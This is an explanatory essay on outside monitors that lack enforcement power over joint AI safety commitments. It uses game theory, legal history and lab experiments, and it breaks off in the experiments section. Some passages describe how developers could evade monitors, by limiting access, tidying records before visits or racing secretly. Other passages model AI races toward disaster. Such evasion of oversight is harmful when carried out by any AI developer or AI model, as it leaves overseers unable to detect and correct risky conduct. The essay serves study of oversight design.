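# Monitors without enforcement power over joint AI safety commitments

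## What a monitor without enforcement power can and cannot do

A monitor without enforcement power is a person or body that checks whether the parties to an agreement keep it but cannot make them keep it. Arms-control treaties and self-policing industries use such monitors. AI companies have made joint safety commitments since 2023, and in 2026 some of them began to allow outside inspections.

Suppose four frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models) all promise to log what their AI agents do on company systems, have a person review every alarm, and keep untested models off the open internet. They then appoint an outside group to monitor them. The group may ask any of the four for any document, interview or login, but it cannot order them to do anything. If it finds that nobody at one company has reviewed an alarm since March, it can tell the company, and perhaps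 the public, but the company decides whether to start reviewing them.

In a joint commitment, several companies or governments (the members) make a promise together, and each carries out its own part. A non-binding monitor is an outside group that may observe, advise and perhaps publish, but cannot order, block or penalise. It lacks enforcement power, which is the right to impose a consequence that a member cannot refuse, such as a fine, a halt to its work or expulsion. The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, also lacks enforcement power. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

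### Seeing and acting

In ordinary speech, monitors, auditors, inspectors and regulators all check what others do. They differ in how much they are allowed to see and how much they are allowed to do about it, and having more access does not imply having more authority to act, or vice versa.

A monitor with the least access sees only what the public can see, such as a released model and the company's own account of its testing. With more access, it can read documents that the member selects, and then interview staff and use internal systems directly. With the most access, it has a permanent presence or can visit without notice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four grades of assurance that rise in much the same way. An auditor at the lower grades relies on what the company provides, while one at the highest grade could rule out serious deception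 by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest grade and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

A monitor's powers can range from advising, through publishing and escalating, to halting and penalising. Escalating means passing an unresolved finding to someone with more power, and much depends on who that is. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss evaluators who work inside a developer with access like that of its own staff. They set out four options for escalation: no agreed route, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, or a government agency. They also warn that developers may be less willing to volunteer if findings can be escalated to a government.

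| Role | What it can usually see | What it can usually do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binding monitor | Whatever the members agree to show | Advise; sometimes publish or escalate |
| Auditor | Non-public records and systems that bear on a stated standard | Give an opinion on whether the member meets the standard |
| Inspector | A site, under a law or treaty, sometimes without notice | Report to the authority that sent it; in some trades, halt work |
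| Regulator | Whatever its statute lets it demand | Order, halt and penalise |

These rows describe typical cases, and real bodies can fit more than one. American meat inspectors, for example, rate high on both scales because a plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

A corporate monitor in American criminal law can observe much of what a company does but cannot order it to do anything. Prosecutors sometimes require a company to accept a monitor when they agree to defer or drop charges against it. Morford (2008), in *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, told prosecutors that the monitor is independent of both company and government, and that it assesses the company and makes recommendations, which the company can accept or decline. If the company declines one, the monitor or the company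 should report the refusal and the company's reasons to the government. Prosecutors may then consider the refusal when they judge whether the company has kept its side of the settlement. A company that ignores its monitor therefore risks prosecution, even though the monitor cannot punish it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a similar division of labour for agreements whose members are governments. An international agency would monitor how states regulate frontier AI, and a separate agreement would stop states without a certified regulatory regime from importing the most advanced chips.

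The heads of three leading AI companies disagree about how much power a monitor should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose reviews would be voluntary at first but might later be required for market access. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours an international forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Each proposal attaches some consequence to the monitor's judgment, or leaves room to add one later.

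### From a hidden problem to a repaired one

A monitor's work helps only if four things happen. The monitor must have access to the part of the member company where the problem is, detect the problem, and report it. The member must then correct it.

Of all the steps in monitoring, members control access most directly. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers usually admit outsiders under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one evaluator that OpenAI admitted in November must involve the company before discussing substantive matters with employees whom OpenAI has not pre-approved. Governments also negotiate limits on access. States must consent to each inspector the International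 Atomic Energy Agency sends, and those inspectors keep to agreed points within declared sites.

Access makes it possible for a monitor to detect existing problems but does not guarantee that it will. A small team on a fixed visit can run out of time. Charnock and colleagues point out that a predictable timetable also lets a developer prepare before a visit by tidying its documents or influencing how its staff behave.

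Reporting can also fail in less visible ways. Members often have the right to redact the monitor's report before publication. Charnock and colleagues describe a stronger device, the exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings altogether and leave the public with little more than the purpose and dates of the visit. An evaluator that hopes for more work from the same company may also soften its conclusions. In each case, the member's engineers can still learn what the monitor found, even if the public does not.

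Correction means that the member responsible for a detected problem repairs it. A promise or an action plan does not count. Charnock and colleagues record one case in which Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring of AI agents less than 24 hours after the evaluation group METR found it. That counts as correction, but a bug that takes a day to fix tests a company's goodwill less than a finding that called for delaying a product by three months would.

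The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, gives a rough idea of how well this last link works over a long period. GAO can recommend changes but cannot impose them. It made 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report*. Legis1 reported that by January 2026 agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations issued five years earlier, while NASA had made no progress over the previous year on four recommendations that GAO ranked as priorities.

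GAO's 77% repair rate, though encouraging, is not a good estimate for AI companies. It covers only problems that GAO found and reported, and it counts repairs made within five years. GAO also has the backing of Congress, which sets the agencies' budgets. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a repair that took five years would come long after the model had gone out of use.

A problem must pass every link, so the shares that pass each one multiply. In accounting, DeAngelo (1981) similarly defined audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. This definition covers detection and reporting, but for a monitor that depends on its members' goodwill, the product must also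 include access and correction.

Suppose problems are spread evenly across the places where they arise, and a monitor has access to 70% of those places. It finds 60% of the problems there and reports 90% of those it finds, and the members fix half of those it reports. Out of 100 problems, 70 are in places the monitor can access. It finds 42 of them and reports about 38, and the members fix about 19.

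| Invented arrangement | Access | Detection | Reporting | Correction | Share of all problems corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enforcement power | 70% | 60% | 90% | 50% | 19% |
| Penalties, access unchanged | 70% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 34% |
| Penalties, access halved | 35% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 17% |

Suppose the monitor gains the power to fine members, and this raises the correction rate from 50% to 90%. Members then fix about 34 problems in 100. But fines also give members a reason to show the monitor less. If access falls by half, the total drops to 17, slightly below the total without penalties. In this example, penalties do more harm than good if access falls below about 39%. Even if members corrected every reported problem, the total could not exceed 38, because the monitor never finds or reports the other 62.

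This arithmetic leaves out deterrence, which is a serious omission, because fines may stop some problems from arising. In the case where access is halved, the monitor without penalties leaves 81 problems in 100 uncorrected, and the one with penalties leaves 83. If the threat of a fine prevented just three problems in every hundred, the penalties would come out ahead again. The example also treats all problems as equally serious, but the places a member closes off first may well contain the worst ones.

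The loss of access in the example also depends on the monitor needing members' consent, which a lawmaker could change. A law that punished members for refusing access would strengthen the first link, and the monitor could then have strong correction without losing access. The difficult case is a monitor that can punish the violations it finds but needs permission to look for them.

### Why several members are harder to watch than one

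Joint commitments allow free-riding, in which a member benefits from the others' restraint without exercising its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping the promise costs a company 10 and brings 4 in public trust to each of the four members, itself included. If all four keep it, each receives 16 and ends 6 ahead. If one company quietly skips its part, it still receives 12 while spending nothing, so it ends 12 ahead and the other three end only 2 ahead. If a second company also skips, the remaining two each spend 10 to receive 8, and they would do better to stop.

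A monitor makes the skipping visible, but that alone changes none of these numbers. For them to change, customers have to leave in response, the other members have to retaliate, or a government has to step in.

The same incentives explain why companies seek joint promises, since a company that holds back alone bears all the disadvantages. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to back international coordination on the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument as being that no company or country can slow development alone.

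Members can also leave, and others can decline to join. Brundage and colleagues warn that partial participation puts the burden of scrutiny on responsible developers and leaves the public exposed to those with the weakest safety practices. Charnock and colleagues see a related problem, that voluntary assessments can create liability and reputational problems for the companies that accept them, while companies that stay out avoid those problems.

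Members also watch how the monitor treats the others. If it publishes a harsh report on one company, the other three see how candour is likely to hurt them, and they can respond by narrowing the monitor's access or withdrawing. Leniency is also a problem, because the three then learn that a breach passes without comment. A monitor that answers to a single company doesn't have to consider how other members will react.

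One advantage of monitoring several companies is that the monitor can compare them, and a flaw it finds in one gives it a reason to check the others. Competitors have set up a shared monitor before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how, after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It later became the first TÜV, the German family of safety-inspection bodies. Because the association also insured boilers, it could presumably refuse to cover an unsafe one, a sanction that a monitor without enforcement power lacks.

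Whether a monitor without enforcement power is worth having depends on whether it reveals problems and whether revealing them leads to correction. To measure detection, a researcher has to know about problems the monitor missed, usually by planting some in advance or waiting for an accident to expose them. To measure correction, a researcher has to check later whether the problems were fixed and work out which ones the member would have fixed anyway.

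## Theory: when information alone keeps members to their word

In the four-company example, exposing the company that skipped its part didn't change anyone's payoffs, because the companies chose only once. If they choose again every quarter, a company that cheats now risks losing the others' cooperation from the next quarter on, so a monitor that can only report may be enough to deter it from cheating. How much cheating the monitor has to catch depends on how tempting cheating is and how much the members value future payoffs.

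### The basic result

Economists usually study this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating. For example, two AI companies might promise each other that a person will review every alarm their AI agents raise. Each earns R in a round when both keep the promise. If only one skips the reviews, it earns T, which is higher than R. If neither reviews the alarms, each earns P, which is lower than R. A unit of profit in the next round is worth δ units now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. It is low if a company is impatient or doubts that there will be many more rounds.

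Neither company can see inside the other, but a monitor can see inside both. If a company cheats in a round, the monitor detects and reports it with probability q. The monitor never accuses an honest company. After a report, cooperation ends for good.

A company that cheats once gains T − R in that round. With probability q the monitor reports it, and the company then earns P instead of R in every later round. Added up and discounted, that loss comes to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

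T − R ≤ q × δ(R − P) / (1 − δ)

Solving for q gives the lowest detection rate that works:

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

A company that planned to cheat in every round until caught would face the same threshold, because its gain and its risk are the same in each round. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Discount factor δ | Detection rate needed per round |
| --- | --- |
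| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.5, which is impossible |

The same thresholds apply to the four companies in the earlier example, because a company gains 6 by breaking the promise and loses 6 a round if the promise collapses. The monitor in the earlier worked example exposed about 38% of all problems. If it exposed breaches at that rate every round, it would deter cheating only when δ is above about 0.73, so it would succeed at 0.8 but not at 0.6.

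A monitor that catches only one breach in four can therefore deter a patient company. But a company that expects the next generation of models to determine who wins the market puts little weight on later rounds. If its discount factor δ were 0.4, even a monitor that caught every breach would not deter it.

The monitor in this game imposes no penalties, so all of the deterrence comes from how the other company reacts to the report. If there is only a 30% chance that it reacts, deterrence at a δ of 0.8 requires a detection rate of 0.83, compared with 0.25 when a reaction is certain. If the chance is below 25%, even perfect detection is not enough. Shorter reactions also require better detection. At the same δ, the required rate is 0.37 if the other company threatens to suspend cooperation for five rounds and 0.69 if it threatens to do so for two. A one-round suspension never deters cheating,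 because the cheater loses less than it gained.

Members may not carry out their threat to stop cooperating after a report of cheating. In the example, both companies can earn 3 a round if they forgive the cheating and resume cooperation, but only 1 if they carry out the threat. A company that expects to be forgiven therefore has little reason to fear a report. The temptation to forgive is probably stronger in a group of four, where ending the arrangement also punishes two members that did nothing wrong.

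### A judge who cannot collect

Two companies that face each other every quarter can retaliate directly, but merchants who rarely meet the same partner twice cannot. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how such merchants might still keep each other honest. It studies medieval Europe, particularly the Champagne fairs, a centre of international trade in the 12th and 13th centuries. Merchants there settled disputes under a private commercial code called the law merchant, whose judges had little power over a trader who had already gone home.

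In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows a partner's history. An honest trade earns each side 1. Cheating an honest partner earns more than 1, and if both cheat they earn nothing. With no further institution, everybody cheats every time. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps a register:

1. Before trading, each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
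2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated may bring a case, at some cost, but only after having paid for the enquiry.
4. The judge, who in this version never errs, awards damages against a cheat.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge records a refusal.

Nobody forces the cheat to pay, but a cheat who refuses loses profitable trade, because later partners consult the register and will not deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. If the fee is Q, a clean record is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), and the cheat pays whenever settling costs less than that. The damages must be large enough to wipe out the profit from cheating and cover the victim's cost of bringing the case, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than disappear.

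The arrangement still works in the paper's most demanding example, where an honest trade earns 1 and cheating earns 7. The enquiry fee is a third of the honest profit, and assets lose half their value when they change hands. Settling a judgment costs the cheat 6, which cancels the extra profit. At a δ of 0.9, a clean record is worth two thirds of a unit per round, or 6 in total, so the cheat is just willing to pay.

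Checking a stranger's record mostly benefits other traders, so people would tend to skip it. The rule about enquiries gives each trader a selfish reason to check, because only those who checked can later complain.

A monitor of AI companies could keep a similar register of findings, and a member could clear its entry by fixing the problem. This would work if the people who read the register could withhold something the member needs. AI companies do not depend on trade with each other, so those readers would have to be customers, insurers or governments. The monitor would also have to look for violations itself, because members of the public seldom know that a company ignored an alarm, whereas a merchant who receives bad cloth knows it and complains.

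The historical evidence for the model is weaker than its logic. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), re-examined the fairs and found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, an otherwise respectful review, mentions research questioning whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. Milgrom and colleagues themselves describe fairs that controlled entry and jailed cheats caught on the premises. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, trade at the fairs took place under enforcement power, and the model shows only that a judge without such power could work in principle.

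### When silence pays the monitor

Milgrom and colleagues also considered a judge who threatens to enter a false judgment against an innocent trader unless the trader pays a bribe. They found that honesty can still hold up. A trader who pays once can expect demands at every later fair, so the trader does better to refuse and skip one round of trade. The judge then loses a fee and gains nothing, so the judge's interest in future business discourages such threats.

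This protection is limited because a trader who pays the bribe can still cheat the next partner and then give up trading, which is attractive if cheating is lucrative enough. With the fee and discount factor of the demanding example, the condition in the paper holds only if cheating earns no more than about 6.3 times as much as honest trade, but in the example it earns seven times as much. So although an honest judge could just sustain trade in this market, the condition fails once the judge can take bribes.

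Milgrom and colleagues left open the case they thought hardest, in which a trader with a real unpaid judgment pays the judge to hide it. Both gain from the deal. A victim of extortion has a reason to resist, but the people harmed by this kind of bribe do not know that it happened.

Jean Tirole had modelled this kind of deal inside organisations in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a supervisor to observe a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence, which it can hide but cannot forge, and the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide it. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for reporting evidence the worker wants hidden, with a reward at least as large as the bribe the worker would offer.

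This can happen to a monitor of AI companies without a bribe, because evaluators value access and the company under review controls it. Suppose an evaluator earns 1 from a company each round and δ is 0.8, so its future work there is worth 4. If a harsh report has an even chance of ending the relationship, it costs the evaluator 2 on average. If silence has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed later, exposure would have to cost the evaluator at least 20, five times the value of that future work, for candour to be worthwhile. An evaluator with a dozen clients and a reputation to protect might well lose that much, but a small one that depends on a single developer would not.

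Softening findings does harm well beyond the breaches it hides, because it also weakens deterrence. At a δ of 0.8, a monitor that discovers 40% of breaches is more than enough to deter cheating. If it keeps quiet about half of the breaches it discovers, members face only a 20% risk of a report, which is below the threshold, and they start to cheat where they would otherwise have complied.

Tirole's remedy, rewarding the monitor for bad news, is difficult to apply to a joint commitment because the members who would have to provide the reward are the ones the monitor reports on. They could still commit to it in advance, before any of them knows whose failings will be reported, by paying into a common fund and fixing the monitor's term so that no single member can end it.

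### Do members break promises on purpose?

All of this treats a breach as a decision. In *On Compliance* (1993), the international law scholars Chayes and Chayes argued that this is usually the wrong way to look at treaties, because states tend to keep their agreements and many breaches involve no calculated choice to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or social and economic conditions may have changed in ways it could not control.

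They adopted the tendency to comply as a working assumption and doubted that anyone could measure it. They asked, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They gave several reasons for finding the assumption plausible. Governments have limited time and do not recalculate the merits of every treaty daily. Bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and an official who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests and need not sign those that don't.

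If this is right, a monitor without enforcement power has most of the tools it needs, because it can clarify what the promise means, help a struggling member and make every member's conduct visible. Penalties would have significant drawbacks and would often be irrelevant to the problem.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties was high, but argued that this was because states mostly promise little more than they would have done anyway. States therefore have little reason to cheat, and their treaties need little enforcement. They illustrated this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She hears equally few mistakes at their concerts and at those in a district that made no cuts. Not noticing that her own orchestras have switched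 to easier music, she decides that rehearsals are useless.

Downs and colleagues defined the depth of cooperation as the distance between what a treaty requires and what a state would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreement deepens. Cutting tariffs by 5% needs only the threat of a two-period punishment, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

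The basic formula gives the same pattern. Here are three promises that AI companies might make, with invented payoffs and a δ of 0.8.

| Promise | Gain from cheating (T − R) | Loss per round if cooperation ends (R − P) | Detection rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety policy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Have a person review every alarm | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Delay a finished model by three months | 9 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

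Even if a monitor caught only one breach in ten, every company would keep a promise to publish a policy, because this promise is easy to keep. Their compliance would not show whether the monitor could hold them to a three-month delay. Counting kept promises is therefore a poor test of a monitor unless one also considers how hard the promises were to keep.

According to the formula, a high chance of discovery deters cheating without later punishment only where the advantage depends on secrecy. The management camp has made a broader claim. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing that a high probability of discovery deters a would-be violator "regardless of the prospect of sanctions", because discovery reduces the benefit of cheating. If nobody reacts to a report and exposure doesn't reduce the advantage, R equals P in the formula and no detection rate is high enough. If exposure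 left the cheat with 2 in the same round instead of 5, a detection rate of two thirds would be enough. This may be true of a state that hides missiles to surprise a neighbour, but not of a company that secretly trained a stronger model, since the company still has the model after everyone finds out.

Chayes and Chayes account better for honest mistakes, which the basic game leaves out. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each round that some member fails by accident and the others treat the report as proof of cheating. At a δ of 0.8, the members lose about 29% of their gains from cooperating, even though nobody cheats. Better detection increases this loss because it finds more accidents. A monitor that can explain why a breach happened is therefore worth more than one that only counts breaches, and it needs access to do this but doesn't need enforcement power.

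The two views lead to different predictions about compliance when promises become more demanding. If most breaches come from ambiguity and incapacity, clearer wording and technical help should keep compliance high. If Downs and colleagues are right, compliance should fall unless enforcement improves. Dai, a political scientist who studied how treaties gather information, points out that Downs and colleagues also showed that each side's expectation of punishment by the other helped to sustain some US–Soviet arms-control agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions.

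An AI company could break the promise about alarms by choice, or because it can't keep it. It may have too few reviewers or an unclear idea of what counts as an alarm, and a monitor can help with both problems. The three-month delay is easy to understand and carry out, so a company that doesn't observe it has almost certainly chosen not to.

### Persuasion with a penalty in reserve

A monitor often cannot tell at first whether a member broke a commitment by mistake or is refusing to comply. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to find out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should begin with advice and persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, and finally suspending or revoking the firm's licence. It steps back down when the firm cooperates. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end with persuasion, at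 the wide base. A firm that broke a rule by mistake will usually fix the problem when someone explains it.

The harshest penalty can deter cheating even if it is rarely used. In the basic game with a δ of 0.4, no monitor can deter cheating by itself, because cheating gains 2 and the other member's lost cooperation has a present value of only 1.33. With a fine of 2.67 for each reported breach, a monitor that catches half of all breaches is just good enough. If the fine deters everyone, nobody ever pays it, and an observer who sees no fines on record might wrongly conclude that persuasion alone had prevented cheating.

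Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed the evidence on American environmental law and found that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He still favored cooperation, and recommended more assistance to firms, more flexible penalties, and compulsory disclosure to supplement enforcement. His findings support the pyramid, but they come from a field where a regulator with legal powers already backed the advice given to firms.

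A monitor without enforcement power can serve as the base of such a pyramid if someone else can impose penalties at the top, as prosecutors can for American corporate monitors. Without that backing, the monitor has to persuade a company that knows nothing will follow if persuasion fails. Laboratory experiments have directly tested the separate question of whether people behave differently when a penalty exists.

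### Monitoring an AI race

In the basic game, a member that cheats gains something for one round before the others respond, but a company that secretly speeds up its research gains a lead it can keep. Several models from 2025 and 2026 account for this lasting lead, and in most of them the speed of the monitor's report matters as much as its accuracy.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two AI firms that profit from being ahead but share a risk of disaster when capabilities outrun safety research. The firms can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does, but each sees what the other has built only after a lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace themselves can therefore race unobserved until the lag has passed, and its rival responds too late to remove the lead. If safety research can keep up with development at half of full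 speed, a six-month lag gives the cheating firm a permanent lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

Pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, firms race even when the lag in learning of each other's progress is short. If it is high enough, they hold back even when the lag lasts years. Between these extremes, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, which can change sharply with the level of danger. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40%, safety moves at half speed, and firms discount the future at 40% a year. If the risk of disaster from outrunning safety is 12% a year, the maximum lag is about four months. If the risk is 20% a year, it is about two years.

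A monitor that reports on unreleased models shortens this lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR as one group that might do it. Such a monitor needs no power over the firms, because the fear of setting off a race deters each firm from breaking its commitment. But it would have to report within weeks or months, since an annual review could miss the period that matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements between states in which hardware verifies compliance in near real time, leaving a defector little chance to build a large lead.

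*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. In its main example, a country earns 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average just under 2.5. The threat to race in response is believable because a country that discovers a breach prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6). If racing were dangerous enough to reverse that preference, the country would keep waiting, and the monitor's report would not deter cheating.

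The agreement in Gan's model also breaks down over time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a secret programme launched later catches up faster. The trailing country needs 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspections must then become more frequent to detect the programme in time, and after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving their cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while a one-month delay in responding cuts it to about 15. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but agreements should still get harder to sustain wherever the means of cheating keep growing during a pause. Even if the 32% detection rate deters countries from trying to break out, one that did try would succeed about two times in three.

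Other theorists doubt that the prisoner's dilemma describes an AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back if its rival does and races only because it fears that the rival won't. With payoffs of 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in three. The monitor's role is then to reassure each state that its rival is holding back, rather than to deter racing, and its checks can be far from perfect.

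*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development for good and learn of the other's stop after a delay. If news travels slowly enough, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on unaware. Faster news does not always help. When firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, quicker confirmation reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first, and this can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Stopping early becomes stable again only when news is faster still, so a partly effective monitor could be worse than a poor one.

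The monitor may also reveal who is ahead, which is more dangerous to reveal than a breach. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of capability and speed wins, and the less safety it kept, the more likely a disaster is. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. In the first row, each team regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster. In the second, the teams are less hostile, but giving up safety brings a bigger advantage.

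| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme hostility, capability matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder hostility, cutting corners matters more | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, teams are safest when they know nothing about their position, because they have to weigh the risk of cutting corners against an average chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, but a leader with a large margin can be careful, so public knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) likewise found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development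 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from people, linking unsafe choices to a player's position in the race, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

A monitor could try to report only whether members keep the promise, without revealing how capable their models are. This is harder with some promises than with others. For example, logs of an AI agent's actions also show what it can do, and a promise to advance no faster than safety research is about capability.

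*Racing to the Precipice* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* model different situations, which is why they seem to give a monitor opposite advice about revealing members' capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and have no agreement to protect, so they use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how hard to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep responding to each other, so the same knowledge lets each hold back without fearing that a rival has a hidden lead. Sharing this information is therefore most likely to help when members already have an agreement worth keeping and can still respond to a breach in time. Without those conditions, the monitor may be safer withholding it.

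## Laboratory experiments: being watched with and without penalties

In the repeated-game model, a monitor's report deters cheating only if somebody reacts to it. To study how people react, economists have paid students to play games in which cheating is profitable, and varied whether the players can see, criticise or fine each other.

Most of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund. In a typical version, four players get 20 tokens each, and every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes a token gets back only 0.4, but the group as a whole gets 1.6. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24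 each. Contributing is like keeping the promise in the four-company example.

In a common-pool game, players are tempted to take too much from a shared resource. Suppose four fishers each have 10 hours to split between fishing and other work. Other work pays 2 an hour, and fishing pays 12 an hour minus 0.25 for every hour the group spends fishing. The group does best if each fishes for 5 hours and earns 45. But if one fisher spends all 10 hours fishing while the others keep to 5, that fisher earns 57.5 and each of the others earns 38.75. If all four follow their own interest, each fishes for 8 hours and earns 36.

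### Fines

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) describe the best-known experiment on penalties in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. They had 112 students in Zurich each play ten rounds of the four-player game with fines and ten without. In the rounds with fines, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. Points also cost the player who assigned them, from 1 token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, and others changed groups every round.

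| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without fines | With fines | Last round without fines | Last round with fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Cooperation collapsed without fines and held steady or grew with them. The players knew when the game would end and could not build reputations, so a purely selfish player would never have paid to fine anyone, but many players did. This partly answers the worry that members of an agreement won't carry out their threats, at least when doing so requires little sacrifice and harms only the cheater.

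The fines also tended to raise the contributions of the people fined. In the groups that stayed together, Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in which players fined someone who had contributed less than the full 20 tokens. In 89% of them, that person contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. But fines destroy money, and at first they left the groups poorer than they would have been without them. Groups that stayed together were better off with fines from the fourth round on, while groups whose members changed were better off only in the last two rounds.

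In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) mention two extra sessions that help to rule out visibility as a partial explanation for the difference. Visibility could have mattered because players in the rounds without fines saw only the group's total. In the extra sessions, players saw every individual contribution but could not fine anyone, and they contributed no more than players who saw only the average. Fehr and Gächter also cite other experiments in which showing individual contributions had no effect on how much players gave or slightly reduced it.

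Visibility alone therefore had no effect in this setting. But the players were anonymous to each other and had no way to express disapproval of what they saw.

### Disapproval

A fine also expresses disapproval, which might matter to its target even without the lost money. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, separated the two effects. They ran the same four-player game with students at Purdue University in the United States and at a university in Lyon. Players could assign each other points only in the middle ten of thirty rounds. In some sessions the points were fines, as in Zurich. In others they only registered disapproval, on a scale from 0 to 10, and cost nobody anything. Players saw every member's contribution in all versions, so visibility was the same throughout.

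Among groups that stayed together, disapproval raised the average contribution from 6.6 tokens in the first ten rounds to 9.0 in the next ten. Fines raised it from 6.0 to 11.1, about twice as large an increase. The two worked about equally well for the first five rounds after they were introduced, but by the tenth, contributions were clearly higher with fines, which suggests that players gradually learned they could ignore disapproval. When the disapproval or fines were withdrawn, contributions fell in all 23 groups.

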